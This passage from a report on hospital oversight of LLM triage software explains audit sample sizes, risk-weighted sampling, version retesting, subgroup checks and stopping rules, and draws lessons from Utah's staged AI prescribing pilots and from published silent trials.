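Suppose auditors read *n* randomly chosen unflagged requests and find no urgent ones. If a share *p* of all unflagged requests is urgent, the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. For small *p*, this limit is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Auditors would therefore need to read about 3,000 requests, and find no urgent ones, to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 unflagged requests is urgent.

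At the lower threshold, the imaginary hospital has about 15,300 unflagged patients a year. Suppose staff confirm that 900 of the flagged patients are urgent.

| Unflagged cases audited, with no misses | Upper limit on the miss rate | Missed patients a year, at most | Sensitivity, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 459 | 66% |
| 300 | 1% | 153 | 85% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 46 | 95% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 15 | 98% |

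Software that misses a third of urgent patients can still get through a 100-case audit without a miss being found. At five minutes a case, the 3,000-case audit takes 250 hours. If the auditors recognise only 80% of the urgent requests they read, they need 3,750 cases. Even if they recognise every urgent request, finding a single miss raises the number of cases needed to about 4,700, because the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7.

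The hospital can audit fewer cases by sampling the riskiest ones more heavily. It might put 10% of its unflagged patients in a high-risk group: those whose scores fell just below the threshold and those who went to an emergency department within two weeks. If this group contained 80% of the misses and the overall miss rate were 1 in 1,000, the group's miss rate would be 8 in 1,000. The hospital could then rule out that overall rate by auditing 375 cases from the group (3 ÷ 0.008) and finding no misses, instead of auditing 3,000 cases drawn from all unflagged patients.

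Sampling high-risk cases more heavily also finds more mistakes to learn from. If the software misses 100 patients a year, 375 random cases would include about two of them, while 375 high-risk cases would include about 20. To estimate the yearly total, the hospital multiplies the misses found in each group by the number of patients each audited case represents, which is about four in the high-risk group (1,530 ÷ 375), and adds the results.

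The saving depends on the 80% figure, though, which could be wrong. If the software gives scalp pain too little weight, patients with arteritis may score far too low to be in the high-risk group. The hospital should still audit a few hundred random cases from outside that group, and change its definition of high risk if it finds misses among them.

### Updates, unequal results and when to stop

An audit applies only to the version the hospital tested. Suppliers update LLMs, sometimes without the customer doing anything, so the contract should fix the exact version and require notice of any change. The instructions, the threshold and the list of departments are part of the version too. *AI Triage in Primary Care* (Alamoudi, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2026) includes version control and periodic retesting among the safeguards that triage software needs to keep its performance from slipping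 as patients and their language change.

Retesting can take fairly little staff time. The hospital keeps 1,000 past requests and runs the old and new versions on them, in the format it uses in practice. If the new version changes 40 ratings, clinicians need to read only those 40 to judge whether it is better or worse. The hospital shouldn't reuse the same requests indefinitely, because a supplier that sees them could tune its software to pass. A locked version also needs occasional retesting. The Zurich no-show model got worse because the hospital's patients and habits changed.

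The hospital should also split its results by language, age and ethnicity. Alamoudi and colleagues suggest acting when sensitivity differs by more than 5% between groups, which is sensible, but a difference that small is hard to measure. To reliably detect a drop from 90% to 85%, the hospital would need about 680 urgent patients in each group, and it has only 1,000 in total. In Kwong and colleagues' second silent trial, the model's sensitivity was 100% for girls, but only six of their kidneys needed surgery, so the true figure could easily be 60%. For small groups, hospitals will have to pool results over several years or with other hospitals, and examine every miss closely in the meantime.

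Staff should be able to report a suspected mistake from the screen where they find it, and the form should include a field for whether software handled the request at any point. Staff may not know, so the record needs to show when software was involved. Scout's developers sent copies of its questions and answers to a separate log so that others could verify what had happened.

The hospital should also decide before launch what would make it stop using the software. Otherwise managers will make that decision after a mistake, when they have already paid for the software and reorganised the clinic around it. In Utah's acne pilot, the company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and once it does, every case immediately goes back to physicians.

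Deaths and serious injuries are too rare, and appear too slowly, to be the only trigger for stopping the software. Suppose the hospital audits 250 random unflagged cases each month and stops the software if that month's audit finds two or more misses. If the true miss rate is 1 in 1,000, the hospital will stop it by chance about once every three years. If the rate is 1 in 150, the audit will reach that threshold in about half of all months, and the hospital will very probably stop the software within three months.

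Stopping means that staff again read every request before acting on the software's rating. At this hospital, that takes 32 hours a week instead of 7.5. If managers have already given those staff other work, the hospital can't follow its own rule, so managers need to specify in the plan who would do the reading.

### What Utah's acne pilot can teach triage

Nolla Health's acne service, which began in Utah in October 2026, is a public example of physician oversight that is reduced in stages. Patients upload photos of their faces and answer health questions, and the AI can prescribe from a short list of creams and gels. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample.

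Other accounts differ on the details. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* gives the second stage as roughly the next 500 patients, and the state's page describes the last stage as a monthly audit of at least 10% of cases. The state also requires two physicians to approve each prescription in the first stage. The company cannot move on until it shows at least 95% agreement between the physicians and the AI, with no missed "hard stops" (cases that the fixed rules should have blocked), across hundreds of cases.

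Tying each step to evidence is a good idea, but a triage service shouldn't copy the numbers. At the imaginary hospital, a program that never flagged anybody would reach 95% agreement, and the first 100 patients would include only about five urgent cases. A patient also has time to complain about a mistake with acne cream, but may not if the mistake is about arteritis. Utah's officials apply the same reasoning by keeping emergencies and unstable patients out of the pilots.

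Agreement rates can also overstate how often physicians agree with an AI. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* covers the state's earlier pilot, in which Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions. Over the first five months, physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals it recommended. The figure rises to 97% if either of two physicians agreed, but the second physician saw only the cases that the first hadn't approved, so the second review could only raise the figure. Physicians also judged 31% of the AI's clinical escalations overly cautious, and the company said it could tune the system to approve more. If it does, the agreement rates measured before tuning will no longer describe the product.

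The state later tightened the rule for moving to the next stage. Doctronic originally needed 250 prescriptions in total, but now needs 250 in each group of medicines. Hospitals should likewise count triage decisions separately for each type of symptom, because a thousand good decisions about sore knees are little evidence that the software can assess headaches.

For triage, a hospital could set conditions like these:

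| Stage | What clinicians check | Evidence for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Every request, without seeing the rating | 100 urgent patients, with sensitivity at least as good as the staff's |
| Approval | Every rating, before it takes effect | 300 urgent patients and 3,000 unflagged requests, with no misses |
| Later review | Every rating, on the same day | Three months with no serious delay and no overdue requests |
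| Sampling | All flagged requests and a weighted sample of the rest | No further step, and back to approval after a major update |

With no misses among 300 urgent patients, the true share missed is probably below 1%. Meeting this condition should add little work, because clinicians already read every request during the approval stage. They would get through 3,000 unflagged requests in about ten weeks and see 300 urgent patients in about four months. They have to record their own rating before they see the software's, or the result will partly measure their willingness to agree with it.

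The software in the earlier examples would never leave the approval stage. Even at the lower threshold it misses 10% of urgent patients, so clinicians would find about 20 misses in 3,000 unflagged requests. This standard may be too strict for a clinic where requests sit unread for days, and such a clinic might reasonably accept software that clearly beats its present performance. Emergency nurses miss about a third of high-acuity patients, and nobody proposes to stop them from working alone. But where staff already read every request promptly, staff and software can each catch some of the other's misses, and loosening the review would lose that benefit.

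No realistic trial will include enough patients with the rarest diseases to show whether the software triages them safely. A hospital that sees a handful of patients with arteritis a year can't collect 300 cases, so it should keep the fixed questions about scalp symptoms and sight at every stage.

Utah's experience also shows why a hospital should involve the reviewers early. In April 2026 the state's medical licensing board called for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot, complaining that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. The state has since set up a joint working group with the board. A hospital can expect a similar reaction if its nurses learn of a system only after launch, and it depends on them to report mistakes.

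### Who does this already?

Silent trials are spreading. *STEP* (2026) cites a review that found 75 of them in 16 countries. In one NHS project, an AI that prioritised chest X-rays for possible lung cancer first ran silently, and the hospital used the results in its safety case, according to *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a trial closer to patient flow, in which Great Ormond Street Hospital in London silently ran a length-of-stay prediction model on 1,052 children's admissions over six months. But hospitals run these trials in very different ways and have no clear guidelines for them, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

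There is much less evidence about what happens after launch. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review from July 2026, found many papers recommending clear ownership and a plan for retiring models, but little direct evidence of how organisations do either. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) analysed a 2023 national survey and found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients and 44% had checked a model for bias. The survey covered all kinds of prediction, so the rates of checking for triage software may well be higher or lower.

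Accreditation of hospitals' AI use is at an early stage. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published guidance advising hospitals to monitor their AI tools, assess them for bias and report safety events confidentially. The two organisations planned to follow it with a voluntary certification, which could show that a hospital has an audit process but not that the audit is large enough to find problems.

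### Can a small hospital afford it?

Nong and colleagues found that hospitals with high operating margins and those in larger systems were more likely to test models on their own patients. Testing is harder for small hospitals partly because ruling out a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases, whatever the hospital's size. A hospital with 2,000 new outpatients a year would have only about 1,530 unflagged requests, so it couldn't finish the audit in a year even if staff read them all.

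Small hospitals can share the work of auditing the software. If ten of them use the same version with the same threshold, each can audit 300 cases and they can pool the results. Each would still have to test its local setup, such as its list of departments and the link to its booking system. They could also require the supplier to pay for an independent audit as a condition of buying, although a single small hospital has little power to insist.

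Hospitals of any size can run several of these safeguards with few resources. A time limit, a named person responsible for each queue and an hourly test request need some organisation but hardly any statistics, and they guard against the failures that coroners have recorded.

A small hospital can also keep reading every request. With 2,000 new outpatients a year, it receives about 38 requests a week, which take a nurse a little over three hours to read. The software could still put the most worrying ones first. The audit is a heavy burden mainly for hospitals that no longer want to read every request. If such a hospital lacks the resources to look for missed patients, it has no evidence that it would be safe to stop.
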